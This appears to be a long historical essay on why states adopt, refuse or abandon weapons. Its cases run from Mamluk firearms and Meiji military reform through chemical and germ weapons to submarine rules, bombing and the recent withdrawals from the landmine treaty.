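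Some evidence from the Mamluk sultanate supports the view that societies have refused firearms for cultural reasons. When the sultans raised units of gunners, they filled them largely with black slaves, whom the Mamluk cavalry regarded as inferiors. In 1498 the young sultan al-Nasir Muhammad gave the commander of one such unit the right to wear clothes reserved for the Mamluk elite and to marry a Circassian slave woman. The cavalry took up arms and killed the commander and about 50 of his 500 men. The sultan's advisers then persuaded him to stop equipping black slaves with guns, although later sultans raised such units again. The chronicler Ibn Iyas thought one Mamluk horseman was worth at least a thousand Ottoman foot soldiers.

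Later historians, among them Robert Irwin, dispute Ayalon's thesis. The Mamluk government's actions show that it wanted firearms. The Mamluks had used cannon in sieges since the mid-fourteenth century. They formed their first units with handguns in 1490, during a war in which they had faced large numbers of Ottoman gunners. In 1503 the sultan Qansuh al-Ghawri sent 500 gunners to Arabia, and later set up another infantry unit with guns. He also had men search for copper to cast cannon and rewarded a man who found saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder. In February 1516 he ordered 200 cannon to Alexandria.

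Choosing the bow also made sense for a horseman. A trained archer could shoot about six arrows a minute, while a gunner managed one shot at most, with less accuracy. Nobody could reload such a gun in the saddle, and making an expert rider fight on foot with a weapon that a recruit could learn in a week would have wasted his training. The article *Mounted Archery and Firearms* criticises Ayalon for never asking whether Mamluk archery was inferior to Ottoman guns.

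Supplies were another problem, because most of the timber, copper and iron around the eastern Mediterranean came from its northern side, much of it under Ottoman control. After 1507 al-Ghawri depended on the Ottomans for copper and wood to fight the Portuguese in the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. The Mamluk elite had also shrunk, from about 12,000 horsemen in the fourteenth century to perhaps 4,000–6,000 in the fifteenth.

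The Ottomans may have won because of how they used their guns. In the 1440s they had met Hungarian armies that chained wagons together into a movable fort, with cannon on top and gunners behind. They copied the method, and at Marj Dabiq they had about 300 such wagons in front of 10,000 foot soldiers. The Mamluks had cannon but no wagon fort, and their cavalry could not break through. The new Mamluk sultan, Tuman Bay, had 100 wagons ready for the next battle, outside Cairo in January 1517, but he lost that battle too.

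The Mamluk sultan had five months to learn tactics the Ottomans had practised for seventy years. The Safavids of Iran, whom Selim had beaten with the same tactics in 1514, could withdraw to a high plateau and burn the land behind them. They built wagons on the Ottoman model and defeated the Uzbeks with them in 1528. The Mamluks had no plateau to retreat to in Egypt, and the Ottomans annexed it before they could finish copying Ottoman methods.

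Ayalon was therefore partly right about pride, but the cavalry's violence in 1498 had more to do with rank than with guns. The horsemen were defending their place in the army against men who wanted clothes, wives and pay like theirs. Nothing in the episode suggests a moral objection to killing with gunpowder.

### Refusal and inability

To judge whether a society refused firearms or could not adopt them, a historian has to know what adoption would have required. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial and organisational demands. The financial demand is mainly the cost of each unit, which is lower if civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational demand is how much the armed forces must change whom they recruit, how they train and which skills earn promotion.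 A state's adoption capacity is its ability to meet both demands.

Rich states have the advantage when an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits. When it is cheap but disruptive, a poorer state with younger institutions may overtake an old military power. Handguns were cheap but disruptive for an army built around horsemen, though cannon were expensive for everyone.

| Case | Money and materials | Organisational change needed | Result |
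|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1543–1600 | Skilled smiths and eager buyers | Modest, since lords already fielded many foot soldiers | Mass adoption |
| Japan and the flintlock, from 1643 | Probably sufficient | Small | No adoption, with no enemy in sight |
| Mamluks, 1490–1517 | Short of metal and timber | Large, since infantry would have displaced the ruling cavalry | Partial adoption, then conquest |
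| Qing China, 1861–95 | Considerable at first | Large | Foreign arms with old institutions |
| Japan, 1862–77 | Scarce | Large | Adoption of arms and institutions together |

A society's access to money and materials is fairly easy to check. Its ability to reorganise is harder to judge, because an elite may call reform impossible when it simply stands to lose from it. A reasonable test is whether the rulers tried. The Mamluk sultans tried repeatedly and met resistance from their own soldiers, so they failed mostly because they were unable to reform. The Tokugawa never tried to adopt the flintlock, so they refused it, though refusing demanded little of them.

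### Qing China and Meiji Japan

In the nineteenth century China and Japan faced the same Western powers. China, under the Qing dynasty, was much richer and more populous and had a centralised civil service, while Japan was divided into feudal domains. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, and Britain and France defeated it again in 1856–60. The court began a limited programme of "self-strengthening" in 1861 but announced broad reforms only in 1901, after Japan had defeated China in 1894–95. The dynasty fell in 1912.

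The Chinese did not refuse modern weapons. *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2016) cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who wrote that the Chinese spent decades buying weapons from Europe but tried to keep their society and economy unchanged. In Horowitz's terms, the Qing met much of the financial demands of adopting new weapons but little of the organisational demands.

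Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, argue that China held on to its old military methods because of its past success. The country had dominated Asia for centuries, so its officials took pride in the old methods and many had a stake in them. In the 1860s conservatives still held that China could defeat the Europeans if it really wished to. Japan had long been weak, and its leaders were more willing to believe that their methods had failed. Haym and Motin call the hold of old practices embeddedness, and expect it to last longer in states that have been dominant for longer.

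Their theory gives culture a real but temporary role that depends on a state's earlier power. Its weakness is that they identify embeddedness by leaders' and officials' resistance to reform, which is also what embeddedness is meant to explain. Two countries are also too few to separate the effects of past dominance from those of other differences between them.

Koyama and colleagues explain the difference between Japan and China by the threats each faced, not by different attitudes. Japan was a small island state where a threat to one part was a threat to the whole, so pooling resources in a central government made sense to nearly everyone. China faced European navies on its coast and Russia on its land frontier, and in 1874 two senior statesmen, Zuo Zongtang and Li Hongzhang, openly disagreed over which front should come first. Defence on several fronts called for strong provinces, but the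 court feared what strong provinces might do. It had already let provincial officials raise their own armies against the Taiping rebellion of 1850–64, and it never fully took that power back.

Geography explains the court's hesitation better than Chinese pride does, but it doesn't explain all the evidence. If geography were the whole cause, Chinese conservatives would have argued about fronts and costs instead of insisting that China could still win in the old way. The two explanations are compatible, since a court that could not decide how to reform had more reason to listen to people who said reform was unnecessary.

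Japan's military reform began under the last shoguns, who formed Western-style infantry, cavalry and artillery from 1862 and turned to French instructors in 1866, though the instructors trained only about 250 men. A new government took power in the emperor's name in 1868, the start of the Meiji period. It modelled its army on France's and its navy on Britain's, abolished the domains, and introduced conscription in 1873.

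Conscription ended the samurai's special role as warriors, and the government cut their stipends drastically to help pay for its reforms. Most of the men who made these changes were samurai themselves. Some other samurai rebelled between 1874 and 1877, the last of them under Saigō Takamori, who had helped bring the new government to power. The conscript army defeated them.

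## Were poison gas and germ weapons renounced because they were of little use?

There is no clear case of a state giving up a useful gun while a well-armed rival threatened it. Poison gas and germ weapons look like better evidence of restraint, because industrial powers that could make them in quantity promised not to use them. Realists reply that these states gave up only what they did not need. Testing that reply requires knowing what the weapons did in battle and whether states held them back even when using them would have helped.

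### What gas achieved in 1915–18

On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened more than 6,000 steel cylinders and let the wind carry 160 tons of chlorine over the French trenches. Fitzgerald (2008), in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*, puts the French losses at more than 1,000 dead and about 4,000 wounded. The French line broke along six kilometres. The German command had hoped for a decisive victory but trusted the new weapon so little that it had no large force ready to follow the cloud. The stalemate returned within days.

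No later attack offered the same chance, because the defenders learned quickly. British soldiers first tied cloth over their mouths, then wore a chemically soaked hood from July 1915 and the small box respirator, which stopped most gases, from 1916. By spring 1917 a chlorine or phosgene attack could still injure many men but killed few who had good masks and training. Russian soldiers, who had few masks, suffered more than half of all gas deaths in the war.

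In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which blisters the skin, so a mask alone was no longer enough protection. Mustard gas caused more than 80 per cent of Britain's roughly 186,000 gas casualties. It also lingered on the ground for days or weeks, which made it awkward for an attacker whose men had to cross the same area.

Fitzgerald estimates that gas caused about 1.3 million casualties and 90,000 deaths, roughly 1 percent of the war's dead. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* lists dependable casualty figures for only four countries. The death toll also understates the effect of gas. American soldiers injured by mustard gas took 46 days on average to recover. At that rate, the American army lost about 3.4 million days of service from its 73,000 gas casualties, equivalent to a full division of 28,000 men being absent for four months.

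The armies of the First World War evidently thought gas was worth having. They used about 3,900 tons of it in 1915 and 65,000 tons in 1918, even though they had plenty of other uses for their factories and guns. But the historian Ludwig Haber, whose father Fritz had directed the German gas programme, judged gas a failure because, unlike the tank and the aeroplane, it complicated the fighting without changing it. Gas was useful but not decisive, largely because both sides had masks and gas of their own.

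### Why the great powers held back in 1939–45

By the Second World War, Germany had much deadlier chemical weapons called nerve agents, which disrupt the signals that control the muscles and can stop a victim's breathing within minutes. The chemist Gerhard Schrader made the first, tabun, in 1936 while looking for a pesticide, according to the Science History Institute's *Know Your World War I Chemical Weapons*. The Allies did not know that Germany had nerve agents. German attacks with tabun and the related agent sarin "would have been devastating and might have altered the outcome", according to a US Army textbook quoted in Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017). Germany made about 12,000 tons of tabun and lost the war without using it on the battlefield.

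Germany had practical reasons not to use gas early in World War II. Legro (2000) writes in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that the German army and its chemists had no qualms about gas, but in 1939 many of the newest agents were not in a form that Germany could deliver. Raw materials were also short, and conventional attacks were succeeding. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* points out that gas would also have contaminated ground that German infantry had to cross behind the tanks. These reasons do not explain why Germany still did not use gas in 1944, when its army was on the defensive and contaminating the Normandy beaches would have helped it.

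Fear of retaliation explains the later years better. In May 1942 Winston Churchill announced that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. He privately thought it "absurd to consider morality on this topic", as The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War* reports. According to Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen*, Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, testified after the war that an Allied gas attack would have crippled the horses the army depended on. Otto Ambros, a chemist close to the Nazi leadership, had also exaggerated the Allied arsenal to Hitler. Germany's restraint was therefore partly due to a mistake, since Hitler would have had less reason to hold back if he had known that the Allies had no nerve agents.

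Little evidence supports the popular explanation that Hitler hated gas because he had suffered a gas attack in 1918. His government was murdering people in gas chambers throughout these years.

Schelling was probably right that the Geneva Protocol could not explain the restraint by itself. Many governments signed it with a reservation that allowed them to reply in kind, which made it a promise not to use gas first. The Allies planned on that basis to use gas only if the enemy did, according to EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied gas policy. They brought gas close to the front in case they needed it. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship carrying mustard bombs in the harbour at Bari, Italy, and the mustard injured more than 600 people. Neither side treated the accident as a reason to begin gas warfare.

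Moral distaste for gas shows most clearly in a distinction that made little practical sense. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, observes that the Allies came to accept burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some still thought it illegitimate to gas them there. But fire was also a substitute for gas, so the Allies gave up little by leaving gas unused. Fitzgerald writes that American aircraft dropped more than 220,000 tons of napalm, magnesium and similar munitions on German and Japanese targets, killing hundreds of thousands of civilians.

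Wars against enemies who could not retaliate with gas help to separate these explanations. In 1935–36 Italian aircraft bombed and sprayed Ethiopian soldiers and civilians with mustard gas. The Ethiopians had no gas and almost no masks. Italy would probably have won with its aircraft and artillery alone, but gas broke up troop concentrations and blocked routes with little risk to Italian soldiers. The League of Nations had imposed limited sanctions because of the invasion, and lifted them soon after Italy won. Japan used gas repeatedly in China, whose troops were also poorly protected, but never on a large scale against the Americans or the British, who could have retaliated with gas.

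Italy used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used gas and germ weapons in China, so the weapons probably had military value. A general taboo should have protected Ethiopians and Chinese too. The pattern fits a bargain between states that could hurt each other. The best counter-example is the United States in the summer of 1945, which did not use gas even though Germany had surrendered and Japan could have done little in reply. But Japan surrendered only a few months after Germany, so nobody can say how long American restraint would have lasted in an invasion of Japan.

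### Iraq, Syria and Ukraine

The superpowers kept large stocks of nerve agents through the Cold War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, was the first treaty to ban possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stock in 2023. Most governments that have used gas in war since 1945 fought enemies who had little or none of it.

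Iraq began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983 to break up attacks by an enemy with about three times its population, and soon added nerve agents. Many of the Iranian volunteers had poor masks or none. In April 1988 Iraqi forces used nerve agent when they retook the Faw peninsula in less than two days, after Iran had held it for two years. Iran accepted a ceasefire that July. Iraq had also rebuilt its army and acquired more tanks, so gas was one of several causes of these victories. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people.

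Iraq faced almost no consequences at the time for using gas. The UN Security Council condemned its use but imposed no penalty, and the United States, which feared an Iranian victory, went on supplying Iraq with intelligence. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq still had chemical weapons but did not use them against an American-led coalition that could have retaliated with far more destructive weapons.

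In *Nowhere to Hide*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) checked 498 reports of chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war and judged 336 credible. They attributed about 98 per cent of these to Bashar al-Assad's government and the rest to the Islamic State group. By May 2020 the institute had raised the credible total to 349.

In August 2013, sarin attacks on suburbs of Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. Syria avoided them by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention and giving up its declared chemical arsenal. Yet about 90 per cent of the confirmed chemical attacks came after that month. Syrian forces turned mainly to chlorine, which they could buy legally for purifying water and load into home-made bombs. Chlorine is far less lethal than sarin, so it was less likely to make headlines. Medical workers counted 188 deaths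 and more than 5,000 injuries from chlorine in about 300 attacks.

Chlorine was useful because it is heavier than air and sinks into the basements where families shelter from explosives, depriving them of refuge from the bombing. Schneider and Lütkefend found that the Syrian government preferred to attack towns rather than rebel positions, even when it was losing at the front, and they conclude that gas helped make communities surrender. Those communities were also under siege and conventional bombardment, so the contribution of gas is hard to isolate.

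Foreign governments punished Syria's gas attacks with force twice, each time after an attack that had killed dozens of people. The United States struck an airbase in April 2017, and it struck several sites with Britain and France in April 2018. Force therefore followed fewer than one in a hundred of the attacks. Even so, Chelsea German's *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Norm Enforcement* treats the reaction to sarin in Syria as different from the response to every earlier violation. The punishment seems to have changed which gas Syria usually used more than whether it used gas.

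Russian forces in Ukraine have used even weaker agents on a much larger scale. In June 2025 the OPCW (2025), the organisation that oversees the convention, reported for the third time that samples from the Ukrainian front contained CS, a common tear gas. The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services confirmed that Russian troops were also using chloropicrin, a choking agent that can kill in enclosed spaces, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025). The services described the use of both agents as standard practice.

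The OPCW's visits confirmed the substance but did not identify who used it. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian investigation assisted by the OPCW has now linked Russian forces to one incident, in which a drone dropped a CS grenade on a Ukrainian position in September 2024. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents since 2022, with soldiers needing medical care in 3,000 of them.

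These grenades seldom kill directly. In mid-2025 Ukraine attributed at least three deaths to them. They drive soldiers out of trenches and shelters into the open, where drones and artillery kill them, and the Dutch ministry says that far more Ukrainians have died this way. According to Fitzgerald, the German command wanted to use gas for the same purpose in 1915. Gas is thus still useful to an army stuck in front of dug-in troops, even when the enemy has good masks.

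Russia has suffered little for using gas. The United States and Britain have sanctioned officials and organisations, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons of war in Ukraine*, but Russia was already under heavy sanctions because of the invasion. On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on it to stop. The day before, Russia's representative at the OPCW had called the accusations groundless and accused Ukraine of using chloropicrin and tear gas, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. The denial fits Price's view that a stigma can outlive violations, since Russia does not openly defend gas as Germany did in 1915, but the stigma has not stopped Russian soldiers from using it thousands of times.

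### How many people privately accept chemical weapons

Governments can condemn gas in public while using it, and ordinary people may also hide what they think. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, tested this on Americans with a list experiment, which lets people express an embarrassing opinion without admitting to it. In a typical design, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of, say, four ordinary items and reports only how many it supports. The other sees the same list plus the sensitive item. If the first group averages 2.00 and the second 2.25, about 25 per cent of people must support the added item, although nobody can tell which ones.

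About 10 per cent of Americans openly supported using chemical weapons in war, and another 15 per cent or so supported it but hid this when asked directly, according to a summary from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022). The hidden share ranged from 10 to 17 per cent across three list experiments. Such experiments are imprecise, and with 1,000 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one item, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. The similar results across the three experiments make the finding more convincing.

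Roughly three-quarters of Americans therefore reject chemical weapons even in private. The silence of the rest depends on what they expect others to think, and some might voice their support if they learned that many people agreed with them or if an attack on the country made gas seem necessary. Blair and his colleagues asked about chemical weapons in general, so the experiments do not show how many people would support gas against a particular enemy in an emergency.

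### Germ weapons and the American decision of 1969

Germ weapons are harder to use than gas. Infected soldiers keep fighting for days before they fall ill, sunlight kills many microbes, and a contagious disease may spread to the attacker's own side. These drawbacks make germs a poor weapon for taking a trench but matter less in an attack on a distant city. In 1970 the World Health Organization estimated that 50 kilograms of dried anthrax spores, released from an aircraft upwind of a city of 500,000, could kill about 95,000 people.

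American field trials in the 1960s suggested that germ weapons would work. In 1965, near Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, military aircraft sprayed the bacteria that cause tularaemia and Q fever towards small ships carrying monkeys. In 1968, near Eniwetok Atoll, a jet released a bacterial toxin that makes people severely ill but seldom kills them. According to calculations in the report on that trial, a single weapon could have caused 30 per cent casualties across 2,400 square kilometres, almost the area of Luxembourg.

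On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up germ weapons entirely and would confine its research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins the following February. His stated reason was that germ weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The trials cast some doubt on the claim that the effects were unpredictable, although a test on monkeys at sea does not show how an epidemic would spread.

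Officials had other reasons too. Protests against tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and a 1968 accident in which nerve agent from an army test apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah, had made chemical and biological weapons an embarrassment. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that a country with nuclear weapons did not need germ weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president making the same point more bluntly: "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Meselson also argued that developing a cheap means of mass killing would only help poorer states to acquire one. Together, these arguments implied that the United States would gain from a ban.

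The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspection system. The United States had already given up its programme and saw little need for inspectors, and the Soviet Union would not have admitted them.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then expanded its own germ weapons programme. From 1973 much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States, described in *Biohazard* (1999) a programme that employed tens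 of thousands of people and prepared smallpox for use in missiles. Outsiders cannot check everything he wrote. He also said that he and his colleagues had believed the American programme was continuing in secret. The treaty provided for no inspections that could have shown them otherwise.

### Whether nuclear weapons made renunciation cheap

Nuclear weapons are the most plausible substitute for germ weapons, since both threaten whole cities. Britain ended its offensive work on germ weapons in the 1950s, after it had tested an atomic bomb. The American reaction to Soviet cheating also fits this explanation. In the 1980s the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention but did not restart the American programme. A bargain based only on reciprocity would have collapsed then, but the United States could keep its side because it already had another way to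 deter a germ attack.

The same reasoning explains why Nixon treated gas differently. In the announcement that ended the germ programme, he promised only that the United States would not use lethal chemical weapons first, and the country kept its stocks for decades. Nuclear weapons were a poor substitute for gas on a battlefield, because a commander could not easily use a nuclear warhead to clear a trench or slow an advance without starting a nuclear war.

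But some states with nuclear weapons still pursued germ weapons, which served purposes for them that nuclear weapons did not. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it built the largest germ weapons programme in history, and Alibek wrote that its planners intended to use germs alongside nuclear weapons in a total war. South Africa ran a secret chemical and biological programme in the 1980s while it was building nuclear bombs.

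Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention have never had nuclear weapons, so having them as a substitute for germ weapons cannot explain why these states joined. Few of them had ever had a germ weapons programme either, and a state with no such weapons and no plan to build them gives up very little by signing.

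## Do weapon bans survive when the threat returns?

Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention have never had to decide whether to risk defeat to keep their promise. Some governments that joined other bans have faced that decision, because they later came to fear that an enemy might conquer them. These bans include the naval powers' promise in the 1930s not to sink merchant ships without warning, and the renunciation of antipersonnel landmines by most of the world's states since 1997.

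### Submarines and merchant ships

At the London naval conference of 1930, Britain wanted to abolish the submarine, but other powers refused, and the delegates settled for a rule on how navies could use it. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or persistently refused to stop. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was calm and land or another ship was near. In November 1936 the signatories restated the rule in a separate protocol that other states could join. Germany joined within weeks, and Britain, the United States and Japan were already parties.

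A submarine could hardly obey this rule. It had no room for a liner's passengers, and surfacing to give a warning was as dangerous as it had been in the First World War.

When war began in September 1939, Germany ordered its submarine captains to obey the restrictions on attacking merchant ships. On the first day of the war with Britain, one of them disobeyed and sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning. The German navy briefly tightened the restrictions, then lifted them step by step, and by mid-October its submarines could attack any British merchant ship on sight. Britain meanwhile armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and ram them if they could.

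The United States broke the rule faster. It had gone to war in 1917 largely because German submarines were sinking merchant ships. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the head of the navy, Admiral Harold Stark, ordered his forces to "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". American planners had discussed this earlier that year. Japan had to import most of its oil and much of its ore and food, and no American surface fleet could yet operate near its coast. By 1945 American submarines had sunk more than 1,100 merchant ships, over half the merchant tonnage that Japan lost.

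This case fits the competition view best. Germany and Japan had both accepted the protocol, so no government could excuse itself by pointing to a rival outside the agreement. Under the bargain view, the United States would have waited to see whether Japanese submarines obeyed the rule. It did not wait, although two years of German attacks in the Atlantic had already made the rule seem ineffective.

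After the war the Nuremberg tribunal tried Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. The judges held that the 1936 protocol was still law. They refused to convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships, which Britain had made part of its naval warning system, but found that sinking neutral ships without warning in declared zones had broken the protocol. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, stated in writing that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. In May 1940 the British Admiralty had ordered its forces to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Because of this Allied practice, the judges did not count the breaches toward Dönitz's sentence. He received ten years for other crimes, and nobody was punished for breaking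 the protocol.

### Bombing from the air

In 1899 the Hague conference that banned gas shells also banned dropping explosives "from balloons or by other similar new methods", but only for five years. The American delegate William Crozier had argued for the time limit. He said balloons could not yet hit anything accurately, but later aircraft might strike precisely and so shorten wars.

The ban lapsed, and by the time a second conference renewed it in 1907, the first powered aircraft had flown. Britain and the United States accepted the renewal, while Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya. The renewed ban applied only if every country in a war had accepted it, so it had no force in the First World War.

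Lawyers drafted rules in 1923 that would have confined bombing to military targets, but no government ratified them. On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the warring states not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. Bombs that fell on London by accident in August 1940 helped end that restraint, but they do not explain why Britain went on bombing cities for nearly five years.

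After France fell in June 1940, Britain had no army on the continent and could attack Germany itself only with bombers. It lost too many of them by day, and their crews could not find their targets at night. An official study in August 1941 found that only about one in three crews who believed they had bombed their target had come within five miles of it. A whole city was the smallest target they could hit reliably. In February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of the civilian population, especially industrial workers.

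British leaders also expected a great deal from bombing. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, had told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". They abandoned restraint because they believed bombing gave them a large advantage and they had nothing else to use, though German arms production kept rising despite the bombing until mid-1944. The American air force followed a similar course in Japan, where a single raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed perhaps 100,000 people.

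### Landmines

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it, and can stay dangerous for decades after the soldiers leave. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months and sign a complete ban. This avoided UN talks in which a single state could block agreement. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, and it came into force in March 1999. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, though mines that only a vehicle can set off remain legal. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

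Many governments joined the Geneva Protocol on the condition that it would no longer bind them if an enemy used gas. The Mine Ban Treaty has no such condition. Its members must keep their promise "under any circumstances", even against an enemy who lays mines. The treaty is therefore a good test of whether countries will obey a ban when their enemies don't. No member left until 2025.

Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine since it invaded in February 2022. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty that bans these mines. They wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) by ICBL-CMC, the campaign that had pressed for the ban. TRT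 World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* quotes Saulius Skvernelis, the speaker of Lithuania's parliament, as saying that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions". Finland followed in April, although its prime minister said that the country faced no immediate military threat.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has had as many withdrawals. All five had voted for the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty and had condemned Russia's use of mines.

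Some of these countries' commanders had seen little need to leave the treaty. ICBL-CMC quote the head of Latvia's armed forces as saying in January 2024 that mines hardly affected armoured units, that minefields needed watching day and night, and that more efficient weapons could do the same job. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his forces could defend the country without leaving the treaty. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. ICBL-CMC have an interest in quoting such opinions, but the officers had no evident reason to play down a weapon they wanted.

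The governments may have valued mines more highly than these officers did. In the summer of 2023, dense Russian minefields, covered by artillery and drones, had helped stop a Ukrainian offensive. But a state can also have good reason to drop a ban when only the risk of war has grown. If war becomes ten times as likely, the expected benefit of having the weapon is ten times as large.

The treaty's withdrawal rules also encourage a state that fears invasion to leave early. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is then at war, it stays bound by the ban until the war ends. This would explain why Finland left while it saw no immediate threat, and why Estonia left although its defence minister said it had no current plans to use mines.

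Of the five countries leaving the mine ban, Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The Polish order would provide more than twenty mines for every metre of the country's borders with Russia and Belarus, though Polish officials have talked of exporting some to allies.

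### Ukraine, cluster munitions and the United States

Ukraine could not lawfully leave the Mine Ban Treaty because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the war with Russia ended. It argued that it had joined relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. It called the invasion a "fundamental change of circumstances", which general treaty law sometimes accepts as a reason for a state to suspend its obligations. The campaign group ICBL-CMC replies that the members wrote this treaty for wartime, so a war cannot count as an unforeseen change.

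The other members agreed with the campaigners, affirming at their December 2025 meeting that the treaty does not allow suspension. Like the judges at Nuremberg, they upheld the rule without imposing a penalty for breaking it. Ukraine did not attend, as Abramson reports. It has since used and produced antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped by drones, according to The National's summary of *Landmine Monitor 2026*.

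In March 2025 Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty against shells and bombs that scatter many small explosives, some of which fail to go off and later kill civilians. It was the first state to do so. Russia had never joined, and neither had the United States, Poland, Finland, Latvia or Estonia. The decision was probably easier because Lithuania's closest allies had not accepted the restriction.

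The United States never joined the mine treaty, because it wanted mines to defend South Korea, but for years it behaved much like a member. Amnesty International USA noted in 2020 that the country had used no antipersonnel mines since 1991 except for one munition in Afghanistan in 2002, had exported none since 1992 and had made none since 1997. The first Trump administration loosened the policy that year. President Biden restored a near-global ban on American use in 2022, then sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024.

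On 2 December 2025 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, rescinded Biden's restrictions on mines. The interim rules of the Department of War (2025) set no geographic limits and let regional commanders authorise mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. Hegseth wrote that mines channel attackers into places where American firepower can destroy them, and that this takes fewer troops. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), reports that American forces may have used air-dropped antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. Researchers inferred this from images. The mine treaty does not ban antivehicle mines.

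### Why Norway stayed

Eight members of the Mine Ban Treaty had a land border with Russia at the start of 2025, and five of them have since left. Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty, and Belarus is Russia's ally, so Norway is the only one of the eight with reason to fear Russia that still fully accepts the ban. No other members have left. The treaty had 166 members before the five departures and reached 162 when Lebanon joined in 2026, while fighting was going on around it.

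Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told Reuters that it was important to keep a worldwide stigma against mines, which maim and kill long after a war ends, as Fouche reported. He also gave a military reason, that Norway has a modern defence system and so does not worry about going without mines, according to UNN's summary of the same interview, *Norway does not plan to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention*. He had already said that mines "have no place in modern warfare", as quoted in *Norway Slams Poland, Baltic States for Withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025).

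If mines have no place in modern warfare, Norway loses nothing by renouncing them. Geography also makes renouncing them easier for Norway. Its land border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the Arctic, far from its main cities. Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long, and the Baltic states are small and mostly flat, with little room to retreat.

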